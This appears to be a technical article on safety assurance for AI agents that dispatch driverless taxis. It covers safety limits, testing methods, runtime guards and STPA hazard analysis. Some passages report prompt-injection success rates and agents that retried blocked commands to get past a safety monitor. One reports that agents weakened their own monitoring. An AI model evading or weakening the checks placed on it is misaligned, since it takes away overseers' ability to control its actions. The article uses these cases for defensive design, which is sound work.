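# Safety assurance for AI agents that dispatch and direct vehicles

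## What a vehicle-dispatching agent decides and what its safety limits are

A vehicle-dispatching agent, or dispatcher, is software that assigns vehicles to trips, routes, waiting places or stops. Ride-hailing companies use dispatchers to match cars with passengers, and mines, ports, warehouses and railways have their own. The dispatcher does not steer or brake. A person does that in an ordinary taxi, while a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has a driving system, the onboard software and sensors that steer, brake and react to traffic.

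Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the public argument about driverless cars concerns the driving system, such as whether the car sees a cyclist or stops in time. But a dispatcher can also send a car that drives faultlessly down a road it should not be on, for example because a closure is missing from the dispatcher's data.

### From a request to a moving car

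Several layers of decisions come between a passenger's request for a driverless car and the car's arrival some minutes later. These layers differ considerably in their pace and in the information they use.

| Layer | What it decides | Pace | What it works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Which car takes which trip, where idle cars wait, when a car goes to charge | Seconds | Requests, car positions, battery levels, feeds of closures and alerts |
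| Route planner | Which roads the car follows | Once per trip, and again after a change | Road map, traffic, closures |
| Driving system | Lane, speed, gaps, when to give way | Many times a second | Cameras and other sensors, on-board map |
| Brakes and steering | Nothing; they carry out commands | Fractions of a second | The latest command |
| Remote assistance | Answers to questions that a car raises | Seconds | Pictures and data from that one car |

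The important boundary for dispatch is between the route planner and the driving system. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vocabulary standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines the driving task as operating a vehicle in traffic in real time, and excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. A European glossary entry, FAME's *Dynamic driving task* (2025), makes the same exclusion. A driving system can therefore pass every test of the driving task and still take a passenger somewhere dangerous.

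The standard defines "dispatch" more narrowly than everyday usage does, as putting a driverless vehicle into service by switching on its driving system. It puts approving each trip and choosing its route under a broader heading, "fleet operations". Here, a dispatching agent is one that dispatches in the everyday sense, by sending a particular vehicle to a particular place.

The driving system provides one backstop. Its designers specify the places, times, speeds and weather in which it may run, which standards call its operational design domain. In one of SAE International's examples, a truck may carry parts from a fenced port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, but only on prescribed roads and in daytime. When a highly automated vehicle leaves this domain, or something on board fails, the driving system must be able to bring it to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the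 trip cannot continue. The standard's term for this stopped state is "minimal risk condition"; UN guidance, as summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, uses "mitigated risk condition".

This backstop offers limited protection. The standard accepts a stop in the car's current path as well as a move to the shoulder or a return to the depot, so a car that the dispatcher sent into a closed street may end up parked there. Some conditions also can't be detected from the car until it is too late, and its cameras can't pick up a flood alert, for example.

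In remote assistance, which runs alongside the chain, people at a distance answer queries from a vehicle or give it guidance, usually without steering it. At the robotaxi company Waymo, for instance, they can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a certain lane or propose a path (Waymo, 2024). SAE International classes choosing destinations and start times as dispatch, not remote assistance, even when the same person does both.

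Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because the company's staff do not follow a vehicle through its journey. They could hardly do so, since about 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, but a considered human answer takes seconds.

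Other operators draw the boundary less clearly. Several described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. At the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), staff can only advise, and a truck that gets no reply should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla wrote that its remote staff can change a car's destination or waypoints, which is a form of dispatching. As a last resort, they can also drive a car directly, at no more than 10 mph. Zoox wrote that it reduces the number of available robotaxis when its helpers are too busy, so the helpers' workload can affect how many vehicles the dispatcher has to assign.

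All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office doubts this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. The dispute matters for dispatch too, because an operator who counts on the car to reject a bad instruction will be tempted to check the instruction less carefully.

### Optimisers, learned policies and language-model agents

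The oldest kind of dispatcher is an optimiser with fixed rules. It scores every pairing of car and passenger, then finds the set of pairings with the highest total score. That set may leave out the highest-scoring pairing. Suppose car A scores 9 with passenger 1 and 8 with passenger 2, while car B scores 7 with passenger 1 and 2 with passenger 2. Sending A to passenger 1 leaves B with passenger 2, for a total of 11. Sending A to passenger 2 and B to passenger 1 gives 15.

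*ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a live dispatcher at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, that repeats its work every two seconds. In each cycle, it lists the candidate driver–rider pairs and predicts how likely the driver is to accept, either side is to cancel, and the trip is to finish. It turns those predictions into scores and solves the assignment with the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard matching method. The whole process has to finish in about 200 milliseconds. The predictions come from a trained model, so the dispatcher does not run entirely on fixed rules, but an engineer can inspect and repeat the calculation that makes the final choice.

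Another kind of dispatcher learns its policy through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Companies have tended to use it for only part of the job. At DiDi, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it estimates the long-run value of a match, for example whether the trip leaves a driver somewhere useful, and a conventional optimiser makes the assignment. In a two-week test across five cities, the learned system alternated every three hours with the system it was compared against, and driver income rose by about 1.3%. The smallest markets had no gain or a slight loss.

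*ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy with a similarly narrow remit. The policy decides whether to offer a pairing immediately or hold it in case a better one appears. It only picks a tier from a short list, and a separate table converts that tier into a waiting time, which cannot exceed a set maximum. Even if training in the simulator produced odd behaviour, the worst the policy can do by itself is make people wait up to that maximum. DiDi deployed the system across its Brazilian market after a 28-day trial covering roughly 100,000 requests a day.

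*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having one trained model build the whole assignment, pair by pair. The model learned from records of completed trips rather than by trial and error, and DiDi tested it on live traffic in five cities outside China. Before the model chooses, a filter removes pairs that break rules such as those on pickup distance and service range. After each choice, the software blocks every remaining pair that involves the same driver or passenger. These rules are mostly commercial, but a safety limit could work the same way, by removing pairs that violate it before the model can select them.

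Researchers have also applied learned dispatch to driverless fleets, where the dispatcher must decide when each car charges as well. *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) addresses dispatch and charging together.

The newest kind is a language-model agent that calls tools. It reads a text description of the fleet and replies with short structured requests, such as "assign car 12 to trip 88", which ordinary software then executes. It can take in information that no one wrote a rule for, such as a police message about a burst water main, but it is hard to scale to large fleets. *RideSkill* (2026) compares several language-model methods and rejects one that calls the model just once per step as infeasible for hundreds to thousands of vehicles, because the input and output become too large.

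In live systems so far, the language model has influenced dispatch only indirectly. Lyu and colleagues describe DiDi's agent, which uses 27 analysis tools to study old trip logs offline and write profiles of groups of drivers and passengers. The live dispatcher only looks up a numerical version of each profile, which takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond per pair. A mistake by the agent can skew a score, but the agent cannot dispatch a car. *Hierarchical Optimization via LLM-Guided Objective Evolution for Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) presents a research design that gives the model more influence by having it write the objective for an optimiser that does the routing.

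A language model might still be able to control a smaller fleet directly. Two hundred robotaxis making two trips an hour each would need a new assignment about every nine seconds, which is enough time for a model to respond. It is less clear whether the model would read the state of the whole fleet correctly each time.

DiDi's live systems also differ from a robotaxi service in that their cars have human drivers, and this difference matters more than the algorithm. A driver can check the dispatcher's decisions by declining a trip or turning round at the edge of a flooded underpass. Results from such a platform therefore show how good the matching is, but very little about what would happen if the cars carried out every command.

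The public knows much less about dispatch in driverless fleets. Waymo (2024) announced that Uber would "manage and dispatch" its cars in Austin and Atlanta. The Austin service began in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and by that December it had 200 cars, with another 100 in Atlanta, according to Axios' *Uber launches autonomous vehicles in Dallas* (2025). Uber does not appear to have disclosed whether the software that dispatches these cars is an optimiser, a learned policy or something else, and Waymo does not appear to have disclosed what kind of dispatcher its own app uses.

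### Hazards and safety limits

A safety limit is a condition that no command may break, whatever the dispatcher would gain by breaking it. Limits exist to keep the fleet out of hazards. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, distinguishes harm, which is damage or injury that has happened, from a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm. A car on a flooded road is therefore a hazard even if the passenger gets home unharmed. Engineers work out which limits a fleet needs by tracing hazards back to the commands that could cause them.

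Safety limits differ in what a dispatcher must know to obey them. Some are fixed, such as a ban on using a particular road, and can be checked with just a map. Others are conditional, such as a ban on trips into an area while a flood alert is in force. The same command can be allowed at 3:00 and forbidden at 3:05, so the check depends on current information from whoever issues the alerts. If the alert feed stops and the software treats the lack of messages as "no alert", it will approve trips into the area even during a flood alert.

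The hardest limits to check are those on what must remain possible later, such as the rule that a car must keep enough charge to reach a depot. Checking that rule requires a forecast of energy use, traffic and depot hours. Because the forecast can be wrong, a sensible operator adds a margin, but each increase in the margin means fewer trips.

Checks inside the car do not catch violations of this sort. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated vehicle faulty high-level commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its remaining fuel budget. Monitors that checked only driving safety (collisions and road edges) detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. The simulator was a simple highway model, so the rates are weak evidence about a real fleet. The zero result does not depend on the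 simulator, however, because a monitor that measures the distance to the next car has no information about which roads are closed. A runtime check on the dispatcher, a separate program that examines each command before it takes effect, must have that information.

An operator needs evidence that its fleet stays within its safety limits, and a safety case is one way to present it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The first UN regulation for fully driverless systems, adopted on 24 June 2026, takes this approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). That duty concerns the driving system, so where one company builds the car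 and another dispatches it, as in Austin, the argument about the car doesn't cover dispatching unless someone extends it.

### An invented fleet of 200 cars

Suppose a company runs 200 driverless electric taxis in one city. The fleet is invented, though its size matches the one in Austin. Its dispatcher receives requests, the position and charge of every car, a list of closed areas, the opening hours of the depots and a feed of flood alerts. It could be an optimiser, a learned policy or a language-model agent; its limits are the same in each case:

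- (a) It may not route a car through a closed area.
- (b) It may not assign a trip that leaves a car unable to reach an open depot.
- (c) It may not start a trip into an area under a flood alert.

Under limit (a), a route must not include any closed road segment. The city may close more streets at any time, but the rule stays the same.

Limit (b) requires a car to have enough charge to reach the passenger, complete the trip and then drive to the nearest open depot. Suppose a car has 20 kilowatt-hours left and needs 13 for the pickup and trip together. If the nearest open depot is 4 kilowatt-hours from the drop-off, the car arrives with 3 to spare. If that depot closes before the car gets there and the next one is 9 kilowatt-hours from the drop-off, the car is 2 short, and the assignment breaks the limit even though nothing about the car or the passenger has changed.

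Limit (c) is conditional, and its wording covers only the start of a trip. A car already inside the area when the alert arrives has not broken any limit, although it may well be in a hazard.

The limits also depend on one another. An empty drive to a depot counts as a trip, so a car is "able to reach" a depot under (b) only if it can get there by a route that (a) and (c) allow. A depot that takes 4 kilowatt-hours to reach in a straight line may take 9 if the car has to go around a closed district, and a depot inside a flood-alert area does not count. A new alert can therefore leave a car with no depot it is able to reach, even if the car was within all three limits a minute earlier.

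## How assuring transport decisions differs from assuring a question-answering model

Companies that build language models publish long documents, called system cards, on how they tested a model before release. Most of those testing methods don't work well for showing that the dispatcher of the invented 200-car fleet keeps to its limits, even if the dispatcher is itself a language model, because they suit a model whose output is for a person to read.

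### How laboratories test a question-answering model

The basic tool for assuring a question-answering model is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a set of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The score, the share of replies that did not help with the harm requested, was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, where the company adds standing safety instructions before the user's text. The grading is strict. In one scenario the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic flagged many replies of this kind for their procedural detail.

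A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test, so developers also count refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests as a bare model and 0.34% of them on the chat site.

In adversarial prompting, testers (often other AI models) try to get the model to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attack prompts, half of them written by an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Other attackers adapt during a conversation. If such an attacker gets 20 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads while working. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time,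 down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, there are output filters, usually smaller trained models that screen a conversation and can block a reply. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filters cautiously enough that they stop some harmless work. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests, and OpenAI its attack prompts, without the production filters, so the finished products are probably safer than those scores suggest. The Gray Swan result is an exception because it comes from a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on.

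OpenAI warns that these scores do not represent error rates in ordinary use, because it built its main benchmarks around cases that earlier models handled badly. The closest figure to an operating failure rate is in the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI also estimated how often disallowed content would appear in a sample resembling real use.

A dispatcher differs from a question-answering model in several ways that affect these tests:

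| | Question-answering model | Vehicle dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| What testers judge | A reply or a conversation | A run of commands, together with the state of the roads and the fleet |
| What comes between output and effect | A person who reads the reply | Software that carries out the command |
| What happens if it declines | The user goes without an answer | A car may stop, or stay, somewhere dangerous |
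| How people state the failure rate | Share of test prompts | Failures per trip, mile or hour |
| What happens if an error repeats | Many users separately get the same bad answer | Many cars may arrive in the same bad place |

### Commands in sequence

A grader can usually tell from a conversation whether a reply helps someone make a weapon, but can't tell from the command "assign car 12 to trip 88" alone whether the assignment is safe. That depends on where car 12 is, what else the dispatcher has ordered and what happens on the roads over the next half hour.

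Suppose ten cars in the invented fleet are low on charge one evening. The only depot within reach has six bays and closes when they are full. The dispatcher gives each car one last trip. Each assignment satisfies limit (b) on its own, because that car could finish its trip and reach an open depot. But the ten assignments together strand four cars, and a test that checked them one at a time would pass them all.

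In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating software agents and concluded that testers must judge whole runs of actions in context. They describe several ways in which classical software testing fits agents badly. The same starting point can lead to different runs, so testers have to decide how much variation is acceptable instead of checking for one exact result. Failures often arise in the interactions between the planner, its memory and its tools, so the whole system can fail even when each part passes its tests. Behaviour can also drift after release as the software and the work around it change, which makes the evidence out of date. These points are the reviewers' own synthesis rather than measurements, but they also counted the papers by focus and found that 105 concentrate on behaviour and only 14 on whether results stay valid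 over time.

A dispatcher also changes the conditions it works in. If it sends 60 cars to a stadium, those cars cause some of the congestion in its next traffic update. A fixed list of prompts cannot reproduce this feedback, so testers need a simulator or a live trial.

Laboratories do test some sequences. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts write a brief for a simulated user, played by another Claude model, and graders judge the whole conversation. Without the chat site's instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of single prompts on suicide and self-harm but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations, plus or minus 14 points. Adding the instructions raised the second figure to 94%. The two tests use different prompts and grading rules, and the simulated users press hard, so length alone may not explain the gap. Still, it would be unwise to infer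 from 1,000 good single assignments that a dispatching agent will make good decisions throughout a night shift.

### No reader before the action

A person usually decides whether to act on a chat model's answer, and may doubt it, check it or ignore it. A ride-hailing driver can similarly decline a trip from a dispatcher. In a driverless fleet, software carries out the assignment, and remote assistance staff do not read it beforehand.

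Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, but a dispatcher can send a car into floodwater without anyone intending harm. For example, a passenger might ask for a ride home, and the dispatcher might approve the trip using a flood-alert feed that is ten minutes old. A dispatcher with a perfect score on refusing harmful requests could still make this mistake. Prompt-injection tests are more useful here, because a language-model dispatcher that reads police messages might act on a forged one, and an operator would want to know how often that happens.

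Output filters have a related problem because the text of a command is the same whether the road is dry or under water. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that the information needed to judge an action arrives in stages. Before an agent observes anything, a check can compare its plan with the user's wishes and the rules. Once sensor data is available, a check can establish whether the system has approval to act in the present conditions. Checking that speed and distance stay within bounds is possible only during movement.

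Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. A clinical procedure has closed one room to visitors, so the second check blocks that part of the plan, even though the instructions were worded correctly.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single layer of checking can ever be enough. This depends partly on what counts as a layer, since they accept that one program could contain all the stages. A dispatcher's operator needs only the weaker claim that a filter that sees only the dispatcher's words cannot enforce limits (a), (b) or (c), because it lacks the road and fleet data those limits depend on.

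### Refusing and stopping

A chat model that is unsure can always decline to answer. Declining works much the same way each time and rarely endangers anyone else. It can still harm a person in crisis who needs an answer, which is why laboratories measure needless refusals.

For a vehicle on the road, the closest equivalent is to stop, and the danger of stopping depends on the place. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of what should happen after a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition, compares places to stop. Stopping in a motorway traffic lane is usually unsafe because other traffic is moving so much faster. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous on urban and rural roads, where the difference in speed is smaller.

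The people at risk may also be outside the car. Tandon et al. (2026) examined public records of driverless cars whose fallback was to slow down or stop. Stopping reduced the immediate risk of a crash, but it also obstructed traffic and emergency crews and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. In Austin, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the response to a shooting, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The crew took another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences. The OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) reports that US regulators have since recorded several cases of driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire engines and have demanded fixes.

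Lawyers have noticed the same weakness in the definitions. A Stanford CIS commentary, written after Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut, argues that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard. According to the commentary, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

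A dispatcher has an additional difficulty, because the effect of withholding a command depends on the car's situation. Giving no new assignment is fine for a car parked at a depot, but it may be the worst choice available for a car carrying a passenger in a flood-alert area. Limit (c) does not help here, since it covers only the start of a trip. The operator must therefore choose a fallback for each situation and produce evidence that it is safe, as it must for ordinary commands.

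### Failures per trip and per mile

Suppose a service runs 500,000 trips a week and makes one assignment per trip. A dispatcher that is right 99.9% of the time, which is better than either of Anthropic's overall scores on harmful requests, would make 500 wrong assignments a week, or about one every 20 minutes. To make only one wrong assignment a year, it could be wrong only once in about 26 million assignments.

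Most wrong assignments would do no harm, such as sending a car to the wrong entrance or making a passenger wait longer than necessary. But if one in 100 wrong assignments put a car into a hazard, there would still be five such cases a week. The 99.9% accuracy figure does not measure this share, which could be one in 100 or one in 100,000 and matters as much for safety as accuracy does.

Road safety has its own measures, such as fatal accidents per mile. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the American rate at a little over 10 per billion miles and consider a target for driverless cars of one death per billion miles. They doubt that the public would be satisfied with a tenfold improvement. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and they quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would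 be a disaster. A plausible target might then be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is comparable to the safety of commercial aircraft.

If the average trip is five miles long, the service covers 2.5 million miles a week and takes 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, to reach a billion miles. In that time, the dispatcher makes 200,000 wrong assignments. If even one of them led to a death, dispatch errors alone would use up the whole allowance under the less demanding of these targets, leaving nothing for deaths caused by the driving system, the brakes or other road users. A stricter target would leave even less room for dispatch errors.

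An operator could not establish rates this low by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing would take around 115,000 years for the aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers in such fields therefore rely on knowledge of how a system works as well as test results, and they present both in a safety case.

### Errors that many cars share

An average rate also doesn't show whether errors cluster. If the 500 wrong assignments were spread evenly through the week, staff could deal with them one by one. But they might all come in a single hour after a faulty map update. The dispatcher is right 99.9% of the time in both cases, but in the second, hundreds of cars could be heading for the same closed bridge.

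When a dispatch agent repeats an error, the vehicles it misdirects can get in each other's way. If it sends ten cars into a closed street, the first nine block the tenth, and all ten may block a fire engine. A question-answering model can also repeat an error. Everyone who asks the same medical question may get the same wrong answer, and many people could come to harm. But those people act separately, and one person's mistake seldom makes another's worse.

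A second system can catch the first one's errors, but how much it helps depends on whether the two fail independently. If each fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that varied components generally make a system more reliable, but they see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent and no strong reason to believe they are. Some situations are hard, and all the components may fail on them at once.

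If the city forgets to post a road closure, the dispatcher, the route planner and any runtime check that reads the same feed will all approve a route through it. The three programs then provide no more protection than one. For the most important limits, an operator needs to know where each check gets its information. A second source, such as reports from cars that have just turned back, may add more protection than a second program.

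### Trusting the component or guarding it

Engineers can respond in broadly two ways to an AI component that nobody can fully vouch for. Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the component itself good enough to rely on, through training, testing and built-in restraints. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers assume that the component will sometimes fail and build the rest of the system so that its failures do little damage.

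Bloomfield and Rushby start from how engineers assure aircraft and nuclear shutdown systems. Those engineers rely mainly on avoiding faults, and they can claim to have done so because they understand the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, since training produces behaviour that nobody has designed step by step. The next best strategy is to tolerate faults by having a simpler component, which they call a guard, check the AI component at runtime. Confidence in the whole system then depends largely on the guard.

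Most of the evidence in a system card belongs to the trustworthiness perspective, because it concerns how the model behaves by itself. Output filters are a kind of guard, but they are usually trained models too. Bloomfield and Rushby have much more confidence in guards that use no machine learning. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a marked block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. A self-driving car is harder to guard this way because the guard has to locate pedestrians, which generally requires machine learning.

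On this scale, dispatch looks more like the aircraft than the car. A dispatcher receives closed streets, battery levels and depot hours as data, so ordinary software can check a proposed command against them without having to recognise a cyclist in the rain. But the guard is no use if the data is wrong, and some of that data comes from a city department that may be slow to report a burst water main.

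Guards can also cause problems. Suppose an engineer implements limit (c) as "block any trip that touches an area under a flood alert". The guard will stop cars from entering, as intended, but it will also reject commands to bring out the cars already inside. The dispatcher, the guard and the alert feed would all be working as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, as opposed to a component failure, and they trace many such failures to engineers drawing the system boundary too narrowly.

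There is still a case for improving the dispatcher itself. A guard can reject 500 bad assignments a week, but each rejection leaves a car or a passenger waiting for a better one, and a dispatcher that makes fewer mistakes causes fewer of these delays. Bloomfield and Rushby treat relying on guards and improving the AI itself as two ends of a spectrum, and they prefer guards. For safety limits, guards seem the better place to start, because an operator can state the limits precisely and inspect the guard.

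Some uncertainty will remain with either approach. One source is the "semantic gap" described in *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020), between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap widens as the environment and the system become more complex, and as the system takes over more decisions from people. For example, limit (a) bans routes through a "closed area" but does not specify whether a street counts as closed when a police officer is waving traffic away and no one has updated the map. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) concludes that numbers alone are not enough to support a safety argument for machine learning. Developers need to combine them with reasoning about why the evidence is relevant, and to keep revising the argument after deployment as they identify remaining and new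 uncertainties.

### Answering and acting

Dispatchers and language models differ much less once the language model can use tools. An agent that sends messages, moves money or deletes files also takes a sequence of actions, often without anyone reviewing each one first. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 16 agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote and only 30.4% for the safety of what they did. Newer models have since replaced the ones those agents used, so the scores are out of date, but the gap shows why a good safety record in conversation is poor evidence that an agent will act safely.

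OpenAI now grades agents on the actions they take as well as on their final response. In simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions, GPT-6 Astra caused an unwanted outcome 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also gave Astra a policy on when to pause for the user's approval, the rate fell to 3.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

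Under that policy, a person again reads the model's output when it matters most. A busy dispatcher can't use the policy as freely. The hypothetical fleet has a new assignment about every nine seconds, and a person who had to check them all would probably end up approving almost everything. Human approval could still work for rare commands, such as reopening a district after a flood.

OpenAI's coding agents have a runtime check similar to a dispatcher's. A second model reviews certain commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a clean result in this test does not show that the model will follow every restriction elsewhere.

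The important distinction is therefore whether a system answers or acts, not whether it involves vehicles. Software that suggests assignments to a human dispatcher is only answering if the dispatcher reads each suggestion and has time to reject it. An agent that can empty a bank account is acting, and so is a language model that dispatches driverless cars. The operator of such a model can borrow tests of agents' actions from AI laboratories, and guards and failure targets from transport.

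Transport's fault-based safety engineering does not account for a component that interferes with its own safeguard. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. A language-model dispatcher should therefore have no permission to edit, pause or reconfigure its runtime check.

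## Hazard analysis: working out which commands are unsafe

A program that checks a dispatcher's commands can only compare them with limits someone has written down. The invented 200-car fleet has three: no routes through closed areas (a), no trips that leave a car unable to reach an open depot (b), and no trips into an area under a flood alert (c). If the fleet needs a fourth limit that nobody has thought of, the dispatcher can break it repeatedly and still pass every test. Even a mathematical proof that the dispatcher keeps the other three would not prevent this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reviews research on specifying and enforcing limits for language-model agents and concludes that specification is the bottleneck.

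Hazard analysis means finding out which limits a system needs. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains step by step. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. In one such case from the handbook, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took these cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks could pull them off.

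### Losses and hazards

STPA starts with losses, meaning anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For the 200-car fleet, these might be a death or injury, damage to a car, and a delay to an ambulance or fire engine.

The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. It must be a state that the operator has some control over and never wants. Heavy rain is therefore not a hazard, because the operator can't control it. A crash of the dispatch software isn't one either. It is a possible cause of a hazard, and listing causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. The handbook recommends keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. The fleet can start with three:

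- H1: a car is on a closed road.
- H2: a car does not have enough charge to reach an open depot.
- H3: a car is in an area under a flood alert.

H3 is already broader than limit (c), because it includes cars that were in the area before the alert.

The US transport department's 2024 white paper by Yu and colleagues gives more general guidance on this early stage. Risk identification is the first of its three steps, followed by assessment and mitigation. Teams usually identify risks by brainstorming and drawing on experience with similar systems. There is little such experience with AI, so the white paper recommends a systematic method, such as STPA. The result is a table of causes, hazards and possible harms. In one example, a traffic control system fails to recognise vehicles and directs others into occupied space. Such a table does not specify which commands a programmer should block.

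The white paper's ranking of AI components could also mislead a dispatcher's operator. It allows lower reliability for "functional" components, which it describes as unrelated to safety, and its examples include traffic prediction for navigation. Dispatch looks similar, so an operator might classify it as functional before working out what its commands can do. STPA avoids this by tracing the commands first. STPA also leaves out probability, which the white paper uses to calculate risk but says is hard to estimate for AI.

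### The control loop

The next step is to draw the system as control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using an algorithm and a "process model", its internal picture of the current situation.

In the 200-car fleet, the dispatcher is the controller and the cars are the process it controls. Feedback includes each car's position and charge. The dispatcher also receives closures, depot hours and flood alerts from outside. Its process model is the information it has stored from all these sources.

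Drawing the control loop can expose mistakes before anyone analyses the commands. For example, the dispatcher might have authority to send cars into a district but no source of flood alerts for it. Remote assistance staff and the dispatcher might both be able to redirect the same car, with no way to resolve conflicting instructions.

The drawing also determines what the analysis can find. In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024) used STPA and several older methods to analyse a model fleet of 100 to 300 driverless cars. They assumed that each car detects closed roads with its own sensors. An analyst who assumes this has little reason to ask what happens if a city's closure list is out of date.

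### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst then takes each command in turn and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, this can happen in four ways:

1. The controller gives the command.
2. The controller does not give the command.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

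The last applies only to commands that stay in force for a time.

In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Layers of System Safety*, Hegde, Yako and colleagues (2019) applied STPA to trip assignment in a driverless ride service. One of the unsafe commands they identified is assigning a trip with a hazardous pickup location, route or destination. Their work shows that the method fits dispatch, but they labelled it an academic example, so it doesn't show how any real service behaves.

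The description of an unsafe command must include the situation that makes it unsafe, since "assign trip" is usually harmless. It must describe the real situation, not the controller's belief about it, as in "The dispatcher assigns a trip across a closed road." Writing "The dispatcher assigns a trip across a road it wrongly believes to be open" adds a cause, which belongs to a later step. The analyst keeps an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails. For example, a car's driving system might stop at the edge of floodwater, but the analyst still lists the command that sent the car there.

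For the 200-car fleet, suppose that "assign trip" stays in force until the trip ends or the dispatcher withdraws it, and that "recall vehicle", which sends a car to a depot, stays in force until the car arrives or the dispatcher cancels it. All four ways then apply to both commands.

Failing to assign a trip can be unsafe, even though the idle car stays where it is. If a car breaks down on a fast road and its passenger is standing on the hard shoulder, that person stays there unless the dispatcher sends another car. Ma and colleagues rated failure to send a second vehicle for passengers after an incident at up to 4 on a five-point risk scale. None of the three hazards listed for the fleet covers this case, and Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe command without a matching hazard as a sign that the list may be missing one. The analyst therefore adds H4: a passenger is waiting in a dangerous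 place.

Failing to recall a car can be worse. Ma and colleagues gave the top risk level to a control centre's failure to send a car to the maintenance centre when it needs to go. In the 200-car fleet, failing to recall a car could leave it in a flood area or let its battery run down.

### From unsafe commands to testable limits

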